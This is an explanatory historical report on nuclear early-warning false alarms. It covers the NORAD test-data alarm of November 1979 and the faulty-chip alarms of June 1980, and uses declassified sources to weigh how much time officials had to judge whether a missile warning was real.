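# Nuclear early-warning false alarms and human judgment in minutes-long decision windows

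## How missile warning works and how many minutes it leaves

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that alerts a government when ballistic missiles are flying toward its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union built such networks during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia run their successors today. A warning gives bombers time to take off, commanders time to board aircraft, and leaders time to launch their own missiles, if they choose, before the attack destroys those missiles.

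A false alarm is a warning of missile attack when no attack is under way, whether the error comes from a sensor, a computer or a person's interpretation. In November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995, warning systems reported or suggested an attack that was not happening, and each time people rejected or questioned the report within minutes. It is hard to tell whether what people could do was limited by too little time or by too little understanding of what the machines were showing them. The answer depends first on how the systems work and how many minutes they leave.

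### From ignition to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and its engines burn for only the first few minutes. According to *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), the missile is about 200 kilometres up when the engines stop and is moving at about 7 kilometres a second. A small upper stage then steers each warhead onto its own path. The warheads coast for about 15 minutes, climbing to about 1,000 kilometres before they fall back into the atmosphere. The missile is bright and easy to spot while its engines burn, but after that it is cold and radar has to track it.

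The US system of 1979 and 1980 used both infrared satellites and radars. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the product of two senators' investigation of the June 1980 alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, gives a clear public description of it. The satellites detected the heat of a missile's burning motor shortly after ignition, and the system compared it with the known signatures of Soviet missiles. Radars then detected the missile itself. The large radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Greenland, England and Alaska, covered the polar route that ICBMs would take, and Marsh put their first contact within 10 minutes of launch. Newer Pave Paws radars in California and Massachusetts scanned the oceans for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Two older radars in the south covered the Gulf of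 Mexico, and one in North Dakota tracked warheads at the end of their flight.

The readings went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed whether North America was under missile attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Omaha, ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon was the President's point of contact, and an underground post at Fort Ritchie in Maryland duplicated it. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, the most important sensors for detecting a submarine attack, fed all four posts directly. Every other sensor fed NORAD alone, and NORAD passed its computed results to the rest. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, and could compare them, which proved very important in June 1980.

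When NORAD's computers flagged a launch, Marsh writes, one team called the sensor sites to ask whether the indication was valid. Another checked the track against a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space. A third reported on solar activity, and intelligence officers added whatever they knew, such as the date of a scheduled Soviet test. The NORAD commander used all this to judge whether the warning was valid.

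The most important cross-check is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar, should detect an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command systems describes the pair as "two independent information sources using different physical principles". A single natural event or broken instrument is unlikely to cause a false detection by both. Sunlight on a high cloud, for example, may look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it will not produce a radar echo from an object coming over the pole.

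Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* points to two gaps in the rule that satellite and radar must agree. First, errors can arise in the computers and links that carry the data, and the rule doesn't protect against these until someone checks what the satellite and radar are actually reporting. Second, both can detect a real rocket launched for a harmless purpose.

### The three conferences

When data looked threatening or even just ambiguous, the command posts assessed it on an emergency telephone call at one of three levels.

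The missile display conference was the lowest level. The duty officers at the four posts took part, and any of them could convene it. They compared displays and tried to work out what the sensors had picked up. The call did not by itself set any forces in motion, and it ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat.

If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Participants could direct early steps to help forces survive, such as getting an airborne command post ready for take-off. The NORAD commander also had to give the assessment a confidence level. According to Marsh, "high" required more than one type of sensor to agree.

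Only the third level, the missile attack conference, included the President. Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened one, and Marsh wrote the same in 1985.

SAC did not have to wait for any of these calls to protect its aircraft. Its commander had authority to send bomber crews to their planes, start the engines and, if necessary, get the bombers into the air. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because bombers on a runway have very few minutes to escape. Bombers can also turn back after takeoff. Because missiles cannot be recalled, arguments about false alarms focus almost entirely on the decision to launch them.

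### The time budget

Marsh, a Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, broke the flight into steps and gave each a plausible duration. The figures are estimates for a system in good working order, since nobody has measured one under attack.

Within 30 seconds of a launch, satellites send a first report that something has happened. Finding the probable launch point and direction takes another minute and a half, and classifying the launch as a threat or not takes another half minute. Radar confirmation then takes 3 to 7 minutes, depending on which radar finds the missile and on the missile's path. The NORAD commander needs about 30 seconds to state a level of confidence.

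Some of the available time must be left at the end for sending and carrying out the launch order. Officers have to encrypt and send it, and crews have to decrypt it, check that it is genuine and unlock the missiles. Marsh allowed 3 minutes for this in an exercise but thought 6 minutes more realistic, because people receiving a real order could react with shock, confusion and denial.

The table shows the subtraction for an ICBM and for an SLBM fired from about 1,000 miles offshore. The ranges cover fast and slow radar confirmation.

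| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left, ICBM (30-minute flight) | Minutes left, SLBM (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection and report | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Classification as threat or no threat | 0.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Radar confirmation | 3 to 7 | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| NORAD commander's assessment | 0.5 | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| President's time, if the order takes 3 minutes | 3 | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
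| President's time, if the order takes 6 minutes | 6 | 14 to 18 | 0 |

The times in the submarine column are alarmingly short. The President has three minutes at best, and that assumes the conferences take no time. If the conferences take a minute each, partly overlapping with the radar's work, Marsh's best case drops to two and a half minutes. A submarine that fires from 500 miles, or sends its missile along a low, flat path that radar picks up late, can leave the President no time. The President could decide earlier by relying on the satellite alone, without confirmation from a second sensor.

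Even the seemingly comfortable warning time for ICBMs is fairly recent. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes of warning. Infrared satellites extended that to 25 or 30 minutes.

Other estimates of the President's decision time are lower than Marsh's figure for an ICBM attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on command and control puts it at less than 10 minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated 3 to 7 minutes, according to a recollection in Robert Gates's memoirs that the National Security Archive reprints. Part of the gap is probably because Marsh counts all the time from the end of the assessment to the last possible order, which includes finding the President, explaining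 the options and discussing them. The rest has to do with submarines. Hart and Goldwater noted that SLBMs could wreck much of the ground-based warning and command network well before the ICBMs arrived. In a combined attack, the President would have to make the whole decision before the SLBMs hit, including the decision about ICBMs still 20 minutes away.

The decision window is the time between a credible warning and the last moment when leaders could still order a response before the reported missiles land. Marsh's figures give a window of about 24.5 minutes for the ICBM and 6.5 minutes for the SLBM, assuming that the warning becomes credible once the system has classified the launch as a threat and that the order takes 3 minutes. The resolution time is the time from the first alarm until those responsible agree whether it is real. An alarm is most dangerous when its resolution time is longer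 than the decision window.

### What governments plan to do with a warning

How much these minutes matter depends on how a government plans to respond to an attack. If it plans to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, no alarm, true or false, forces a hurried decision about launching missiles. Under a policy of launch on warning, a government plans to fire on sensor evidence before any reported warhead has landed, so it must decide within those minutes.

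The phrase "launch under attack" often causes confusion because it has two meanings. In US risk models such as Marsh's and Barrett's, it means launching only after two kinds of sensor agree, even if nothing has exploded. This is launching on warning with a higher standard of evidence, and Barrett too says the postures differ in how much evidence has to arrive before anyone starts deciding. In accounts of Soviet practice, the phrase means launching only after the first nuclear detonations, while the rest of the attack is still on its way. A false alarm in both kinds of sensor at once could meet the US condition but not the Soviet one, which requires real detonations.

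Marsh wrote in 1985 that the United States had a launch-under-attack policy in the two-sensor sense, but no policy of launching on a single detection. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that adding launch under attack to US war plans in the late 1970s weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Including the option in a plan does not oblige a President to use it. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) observed that American officials have usually played it down and advocated retaliation after an attack, which allows more time to think.

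*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains why Soviet planners rejected launch on warning when they considered it around the end of the 1960s. They had no radars stationed far forward, and those on Soviet territory could not detect incoming missiles early enough. Satellites later provided an independent check but no useful extra time. The planners also saw little need to launch quickly, because US missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos, and enough of it would survive to retaliate.

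In the Soviet procedure, an alarm graded by size, from "a single target" to "a massive launch", went to the General Staff, probably after evaluation at lower command centres. The General Staff duty officer then set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union hardened its missiles and command links so that it could fire during an attack, but the leaders would still wait for the explosions before deciding to launch.

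Americans at the time often believed something quite different. Marsh cited public hints from Soviet officials in 1982 and 1983 about launch on warning and automatic retaliation, and took Soviet doctrine to be pre-emptive. Podvig's version seems better supported because it draws on interviews, insiders' writings and some Soviet documents, while the American reading relied on speeches. But Podvig concedes that the record is fragmentary, and that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning if its leaders had wanted to.

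### The systems and policies of 2025 and 2026

The American warning system is organised much as it was in 1980. Satellites still detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars at sites including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom still track the missile in mid-course, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which the Congressional Research Service dates from 2011, have replaced those of the 1970s, and the Space Force is preparing their successors. US Strategic Command has taken over SAC's role, and dual phenomenology remains the official rule.

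Russia's system is harder to judge from outside. It has plenty of radars, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's status page, *Early warning*, lists working stations from Kaliningrad on the Baltic to Mishelevka in Siberia. The satellites are the weak point. The page lists four of the six launched since 2015 as possibly operational in January 2026. Four should be enough for continuous coverage of the places from which missiles might come, though reliable detection would probably take ten. But in late December 2025 Podvig wrote that only one appeared to be working, and soon afterwards that the satellites "may not be dead yet". If the satellites are unreliable, Russia has only its radars to rely on.

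Russian policy has become more explicit but not much clearer. The 2020 doctrine reserves a right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Global Zero's *A Closer Look At Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* reads the 2020 text as confirming a launch-on-warning posture. Podvig agrees that the wording allows for one but doubts that it is the preferred option. The published text may serve to keep an attacker uncertain, and the considerations that led Soviet planners to wait have not changed. How Russian commanders would handle an alarm is not public.

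### Why alarms were routine

The famous false alarms occurred amid constant smaller ones. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences at US command posts in 1979, more than four a day, and another 78 held to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69, or about twelve routine conferences a day and one threat evaluation every two or three days.

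Any system that must not miss a launch will produce false alarms. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared signals that resemble a missile's. A detection threshold low enough to catch every missile will also pick up these events, and one high enough to exclude them all could miss a real missile. Marsh describes a trade between two errors, failing to respond to a real attack and responding to an imaginary one. With a given set of sensors, nobody can reduce one without raising the other. The designers chose a sensitive system and left people to sort real launches from false alarms. Staff also convened some of the routine calls without any detection, because they had moved or reconfigured a sensor and it might produce odd readings.

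The conference counts are imperfect evidence of danger. Marsh's later figures show conferences on possible threats climbing to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet test launches and new criteria for calling a conference. Over the same years, threat assessment conferences fell from two a year to none. Some of that fall was surely improvement, but NORAD had also changed its procedure and would now probably not call a threat assessment conference if the sensor site reported nothing. According to the National Security Archive, Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

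The check that exposes a false alarm depends on where the error began. Some errors begin in the computers rather than in nature. Simulated attack data reached NORAD's live displays in 1979, and a failing chip put imaginary missiles into NORAD's messages in 1980. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might produce false data two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. In such cases the sensors have detected nothing, so anyone with access to their direct readings can quickly see that the alarm is false.

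Natural phenomena can also cause false alarms in a sensor that is working as designed, as in 1983, when Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. Rechecking the same satellite is little help, since it may well repeat the error. Radar, or another instrument that sunlight can't trigger, provides a more useful check.

Other false alarms come from real objects that people or software misread. Examples include the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 and the objects that led to two lesser-known threat assessment conferences. In October 1979, a US radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and its impact. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the projected threat area for one of them looked unusual. A second sensor can make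 this kind of alarm more convincing because it can detect the same object. To reject the alarm, people need to know what launches were planned or track where the object is going, and tracking uses up part of the decision window.

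## Checking an alarm against other sensors: NORAD, November 1979

An independent check on an alarm uses a second source of evidence that the suspected fault could not have affected. Under dual phenomenology, radar is an independent check on the satellites. If four command posts get their data from one computer and that computer is wrong, all four will display the same false attack, so their agreement does not confirm the alarm.

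Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that the warning of 9 November 1979 did not appear to be a local glitch, because it was showing at NORAD, at SAC, in the Pentagon and at the alternate command center. But all of these posts had received the warning from NORAD's computers, so the agreement among their screens showed only that the communication lines were working.

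Whether a check is independent depends on where the fault is. SAC's direct feed from the satellites is an independent check on NORAD's computers, but not on the satellites themselves. When a sensor detects nothing, that counts against an attack only if the sensor is working and the missiles should already have come into its view. Two minutes after a supposed ICBM launch, a blank reading from a radar in Greenland is little evidence against an attack, because the missiles would still be too far away. A satellite should pick up the burning motors almost at once, so if it has detected nothing by then, that is strong evidence against a launch.

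### Six minutes on 9 November

On the morning of 9 November, NORAD was running a simulated Soviet attack through its computers as a test, and the data got into the live missile-warning display. The best account of what followed is a top-secret memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the memo with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

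NORAD's duty staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, and they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass missile raid. The computers had automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the President.

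Within 60 seconds of the first alarm, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon had found anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced, and officers at NORAD began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected none and the satellites had registered no launches. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers went back to the raw satellite data and checked with the radars around the country. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference had judged the threat false.

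Brown told Carter that the satellites, their data links and the radars were all operating normally. Without that assurance, the blank readings would have been ambiguous. Wright says the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down, or if the radars had happened to pick up an unrelated launch. The size of the imaginary attack also helped, because although a working sensor might conceivably miss one missile, several kinds of sensor could not all miss 200.

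RAF Fylingdales, a radar station in Yorkshire, had both an alarm indicator operated by NORAD's system and its own radar screens. According to Ministry of Defence (1979) letters to Downing Street, the indicators at Fylingdales and three other British operations centers went to an advanced alert state, while the Fylingdales radars showed no threat. Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, asked how the staff had identified the error so quickly. The ministry replied that they were in constant voice contact with NORAD and had found nothing on their own displays to support the alarm. They also knew that NORAD had just been running an exercise with frequent changes to its displays, so they treated the warning as suspect and kept checking their equipment. NORAD confirmed almost immediately that neither the three northern radars nor any other warning system had detected anything.

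The Fylingdales staff knew about the exercise, which gave them a plausible innocent cause for the alarm that no sensor could have provided. This knowledge alone would have been a poor reason to reject the alarm, since a real attack could also come during an exercise. But the radar screens were also blank, and together these facts made a false alarm much more likely than a real one.

Accounts differ on how long this took. The Ministry of Defence wrote that NORAD had called the warning false within a minute of the original notification. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data was transmitted for three minutes, and that NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data appeared. The National Security Archive, in a later posting of documents, also gives eight minutes, and says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. These accounts probably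 measure to different endpoints, such as the first word by telephone, the conference's judgment and NORAD's formal statement.

The alarm therefore took about six to eight minutes to resolve, well within the decision window of about 24.5 minutes that Marsh's figures imply for an ICBM attack. For missiles from nearby submarines, the window is only about 6.5 minutes, so formal agreement came barely in time or slightly too late. But the officers had strong grounds for doubt after the first minute.

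### What the commands did meanwhile

NORAD launched ten fighters. The Ministry of Defence letters list two from Oregon, two from Michigan and six from British Columbia. According to the State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a cable for briefing NATO allies, none carried nuclear weapons, and controllers recalled them within a few minutes. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a President could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board. In Britain, the Royal Air Force ordered the crews of some Phantom fighters to their cockpits as a precaution, but staff diagnosed the fault before the crews climbed in.

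Nobody convened a missile attack conference. Brown's memo also states explicitly that commanders activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no higher alert for any US nuclear force. Popular accounts often contradict this. Wright describes missile crews going on heightened alert and bomber crews running to their planes, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes bomber and missile forces on "full alert". Brown had a motive to reassure the President, but he was writing in a secret document within two weeks of the event, with access to the commands' own reports. The detail about bomber crews may come from June 1980, when SAC did order crews to start their engines.

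The launch of the fighters and the command aircraft bothered Brown, who told Carter that mistakes had been made and that the procedures for launching both were under review. Commanders take such precautions while others are still assessing the warning, so an independent check can stop an alarm before it reaches the President and still come too late to prevent aircraft from taking off.

### Why "the wrong tape" is imprecise

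Test software was running on NORAD's computers for a legitimate purpose, and it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Most retellings instead blame someone for loading the wrong tape. Wright writes that a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape, and PBS gives much the same account. That version comes from press reports based on Pentagon briefings, and the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. The State Department came closer than the newspapers when it told allies that NORAD had sent out part of a recorded test scenario by mistake.

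The 1979 software test ran on the same system used to detect missiles because NORAD had nowhere else to run it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a computer system called 427M that was handling live warnings while engineers were still developing it. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. It was due to reach initial operational capability in 1976, but by 1981 the target had slipped to November of that year.

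Better training might have been enough if a careless operator had picked up the wrong tape, but if test data could reach the live display even during a properly planned test, NORAD needed to run tests on separate computers.

How the data crossed over remains unknown. In late November 1979 a Pentagon spokesman, Thomas Ross, announced that investigators had found and corrected the cause, according to *Cable Briefs* (1979) in New Zealand's The Press. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, was less certain in a March 1980 letter to the Air Force chief of staff (Hartinger, 1980). He reported that a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents had worked for four months. It ran its last test on 14 February and still could not reproduce how a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Because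 investigators could not say what had gone wrong, Ross's claim is defensible only in the narrow sense that they knew what had appeared on the display and had forbidden the connection that made it possible.

Officers rejected the alarm within minutes, though it was still unexplained four months later. They could do so without knowing anything about the Message Generator Recorder because the sensors contradicted the display.

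Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases of test data passing as real in the week before that assurance. On 5 March, during trials of a Pave Paws radar not yet in service, the radar's computer identified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite system, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly and sent test data out as live data. NORAD convened a missile display conference each time, one minute after the simulation began on 5 March and four minutes after the switching order on 6 March. No forces reacted to either alarm.

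Test data still got into the live system, but the new safeguards had made it much easier to recognise. A general was watching both tests. For the second, NORAD had told every user about it 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in its command post and opened a telephone line to all the participants. These precautions worked by giving people the kind of background knowledge that had helped at Fylingdales.

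A more thorough solution was to test software on a separate computer. When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD after the incident and asked why anyone had allowed development testing on the live computers, the briefers said that NORAD had already requested a separate test computer. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the meeting, the request had failed for "lack of funds". After the false alarm, NORAD set up a $16 million test facility elsewhere in Colorado Springs, with equipment equivalent to the system inside Cheyenne Mountain. By comparison, GAO cites an Air Force inspector's finding that 427M as a whole had run $80 million to $100 million over budget. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested software on the live system.

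### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. In his account, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles are on their way. Brzezinski asks for confirmation and wants to know that SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls again to say the number is now 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from telephoning the President when Odom calls a third time to say that the other warning systems have detected no launches. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes that someone had mistakenly put into the computer.

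UPI (2019) describes NORAD analysts staring at their monitors at 3 a.m. The tapes point to November 1979, but the hour does not, since that alarm came at nearly nine in the morning in Colorado. The Pentagon's statement on the day of the alarm, which the British embassy cabled to London, gives 10:50 a.m. Washington time as the time when staff loaded the test tape. The Ministry of Defence recorded the alarm in Britain at 4:08 p.m., or 11:08 a.m. in Washington. The 18-minute difference may be the interval between loading the tape and the escape of its data, or one of the times may be wrong. The ministry's letter contains at least one error, since it gives the month as October. *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), NTI's summary of a newspaper report from the day after the alarm, also puts the alert in the morning.

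The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the hour much better. Hart and Goldwater put its start at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written three days later, also places the conference call in the early morning. Odom wrote in a note, quoted by the National Security Archive, that he had monitored the call and found it "eerie".

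Other details also favour June. SAC was preparing its bombers for take-off that night, which would explain Brzezinski's question about the planes, whereas Brown reported no such activity in November. The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* reported a Pentagon spokesman's account that word had reached the White House, but that the alert ended before anyone could tell Carter or Brown. This is roughly what Gates describes. The figure of 2,200 may also point to June, because the faulty chip of June 1980 was replacing zeros with 2s, but the figure of 250 doesn't fit that pattern. Both figures are weak evidence because they passed through two people's memories.

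Writers have disagreed about the date of the call, sometimes by accident. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Inter Press Service published almost the same text without the passage about 1980, so in that version the call seems to follow the alarm of 9 November.

The Mount Hebo false alarm of 3 October 1979 may have added to the confusion. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon telephoned Odom because the radar had indicated a submarine-launched missile heading for a point in the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officers should technically have started a different kind of call, which would also have included Brzezinski and Brown. They considered doing so. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom was left wondering how to use the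 remaining four or five minutes. Odom therefore had at least two night-time alarms to remember, whereas the famous one of November 1979 happened during office hours.

The call probably took place in June 1980, and Brzezinski or Gates later added the November tape to the story. No document from either date confirms this, and the dialogue rests on Gates's recollection of what Brzezinski told him. If the call did take place in November 1979, that month's alarm came within a minute of reaching the President; if not, it went no further than the threat assessment conference. Hart's other question at NORAD supports the June date, because he asked why nobody had informed the President or the Secretary of Defense in November. The briefers answered that almost from the outset NORAD officials had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

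### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 November, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message for Carter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, about the false alarm. The text is preserved with Vance (1979), the secretary's evening report to the President. Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" whatever had produced it. He thought it was worse that, according to press reports, no senior official had known, because the world could then come to the edge of a catastrophe without the President being aware of it. He wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

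A warning system sensitive enough to catch every launch cannot meet that demand. The complaint about the President is harder to dismiss, though it has a reasonable answer. If officers telephone him in the first minute, he has more time to decide, but they may be reporting an alarm that they would soon have ruled out by checking the satellite data.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message about the alert was sincere. NATO ministers were due to decide in December whether to base new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom (1979) called the message the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no need for another protest. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside that argument.

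Shulman wrote in a State Department (1979) memo of 16 November that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. He thought it unwise to look for hidden political purposes in the Soviet question, since Americans would surely worry if they learned that a similar Soviet alert had sent up a dozen planes. He called the tone of the draft reply "gratuitously snotty" and suggested telling Moscow that its concern was understandable and that the press accounts were incomplete.

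The United States sent the harder version of its reply, partly because Vance approved it by accident. In the text, which a State Department official gave the Soviet embassy on 4 December, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its strategic forces were under reliable control. It did not address his demand that there be no errors or give Moscow any way to check for itself. American officers could compare NORAD's display with data from their own satellites and radars, but a Soviet officer who detected the fighters and the command aircraft taking off would have had no access to the evidence that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive notes that it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert before the newspapers reported it.

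On 19 December, after the NATO meeting had ended, the Soviet embassy delivered another note calling the American answer unsatisfactory and the original concern "profound and natural". The timing is weak evidence that the Soviet leaders had been worried about more than the new missiles.

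## Rejecting an alarm without knowing its cause: the faulty chip of June 1980

Rejecting an alarm requires different evidence from explaining it. Officers can reject one by establishing that no missiles are coming, which can be done in minutes if the satellites and radars are working. Engineers may then need months to find the fault or event that caused it. Finding a fault would not by itself rule out an attack, because a computer could break down on the day of a real one.

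Between 28 May and 6 June 1980, a fault at NORAD put nonexistent missiles on the displays of other American command posts three times. Officers dismissed all three alarms within minutes, before anyone knew the cause. But on 3 June the alert continued for about half an hour after they had stopped believing the warning.

The first episode, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The main source for it is the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown's memo to President Carter about all three episodes. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone took precautions. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the fault when false missiles appeared again six days later.

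### The night of 3 June

The timeline below combines Brown's memo with two other accounts. Hart and Goldwater drew partly on interviews with Air Force personnel, and Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, set out NORAD's own chronology seven weeks after the event. The timeline counts minutes from the first false number on SAC's display, at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time.

| Minute | Event | Source of the timing |
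|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs. Eighteen seconds later the number rises, quickly reaching 200. | Hart and Goldwater; Department of Defense |
| 2 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. | Budura; Department of Defense |
| 3 | NORAD gives the all-clear: no sensor has detected a missile. | Budura |
| 4 | With the display clear, SAC tells crews to stop the engines but stay aboard. | Budura |
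| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs. | Department of Defense |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 SLBMs. | Department of Defense |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference. Its display soon shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed. | Budura; Department of Defense |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false. | Budura |
| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference. | Budura |
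| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. | Budura |
| 29 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack. | Budura |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. | Department of Defense; Budura |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. | Department of Defense |

At Andrews Air Force Base, the President's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. According to a Pentagon fact sheet of 4 June, a senior watch officer held it there because the SLBMs had disappeared from the Pentagon's display. But the Pacific aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

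The accounts agree on the outline but differ on several points. In Hart and Goldwater's account, SAC telephones NORAD about the display and hears that NORAD has no sign of a launch. They describe the order to start engines only after this call. Brown's memo mentions no such call, and in Budura's chronology the all-clear came a minute after the order. If events happened in the order the senators describe, SAC started its engines after learning that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Brown's memo also omits the order to stop the engines, so a reader might think they ran for half an hour.

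The most important disagreement is over when NORAD judged the alarm false. Brown and the two senators place NORAD's assessment after the threat assessment conference began, which suggests that the conference was needed to get it. In Budura's chronology, NORAD judged the information false at minute 15, nine minutes before the Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference. NORAD may well have given its assessment twice, first informally and then formally.

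In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the Secretary of State that each June alarm had lasted "about three minutes". Officers took roughly that long to recognise the error, but on 3 June the commands spent ten times as long reacting to it.

Later accounts sometimes make the alarm sound more convincing than it was. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, writes that all the main warning centers received notice of a large attack. But NORAD's own missile-warning display showed nothing, and according to Budura, neither did the one at Fort Ritchie. Wright also writes that missile launch officers were standing by for orders. As the National Security Archive notes, a New York Times story of 18 June 1980 also reported that missile crews were put on a higher alert, but the Pentagon's internal account of the incident does not mention this.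 A summary that the Pentagon prepared for Congress said the overall US defense posture had not changed. The claim about the missile crews is therefore doubtful, though its absence from the official accounts does not disprove it.

### How zeros became missiles

The fault was in the equipment NORAD used to send its conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD's main computer analysed the sensor data. A minicomputer called a communications multiplexer then put the results into messages for SAC, the Pentagon, Fort Ritchie and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, where they appeared automatically on the displays.

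NORAD sent these messages all the time, even when it had nothing to report, so that the other posts could tell whether their lines were working. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but the multiplexer normally put zeros in the spaces for the numbers of SLBMs and ICBMs.

A 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer then in use began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200. Hart and Goldwater found that the errors appeared at random command posts and in random parts of the message. The result looked just like a warning, so the receiving equipment had no basis for treating it as a broken test message.

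NORAD's staff could not see any of this. Their display got its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, and they had no display of the messages they were sending out. When SAC reported missiles, NORAD could truthfully answer that it saw none, but it could not tell SAC where the numbers were coming from.

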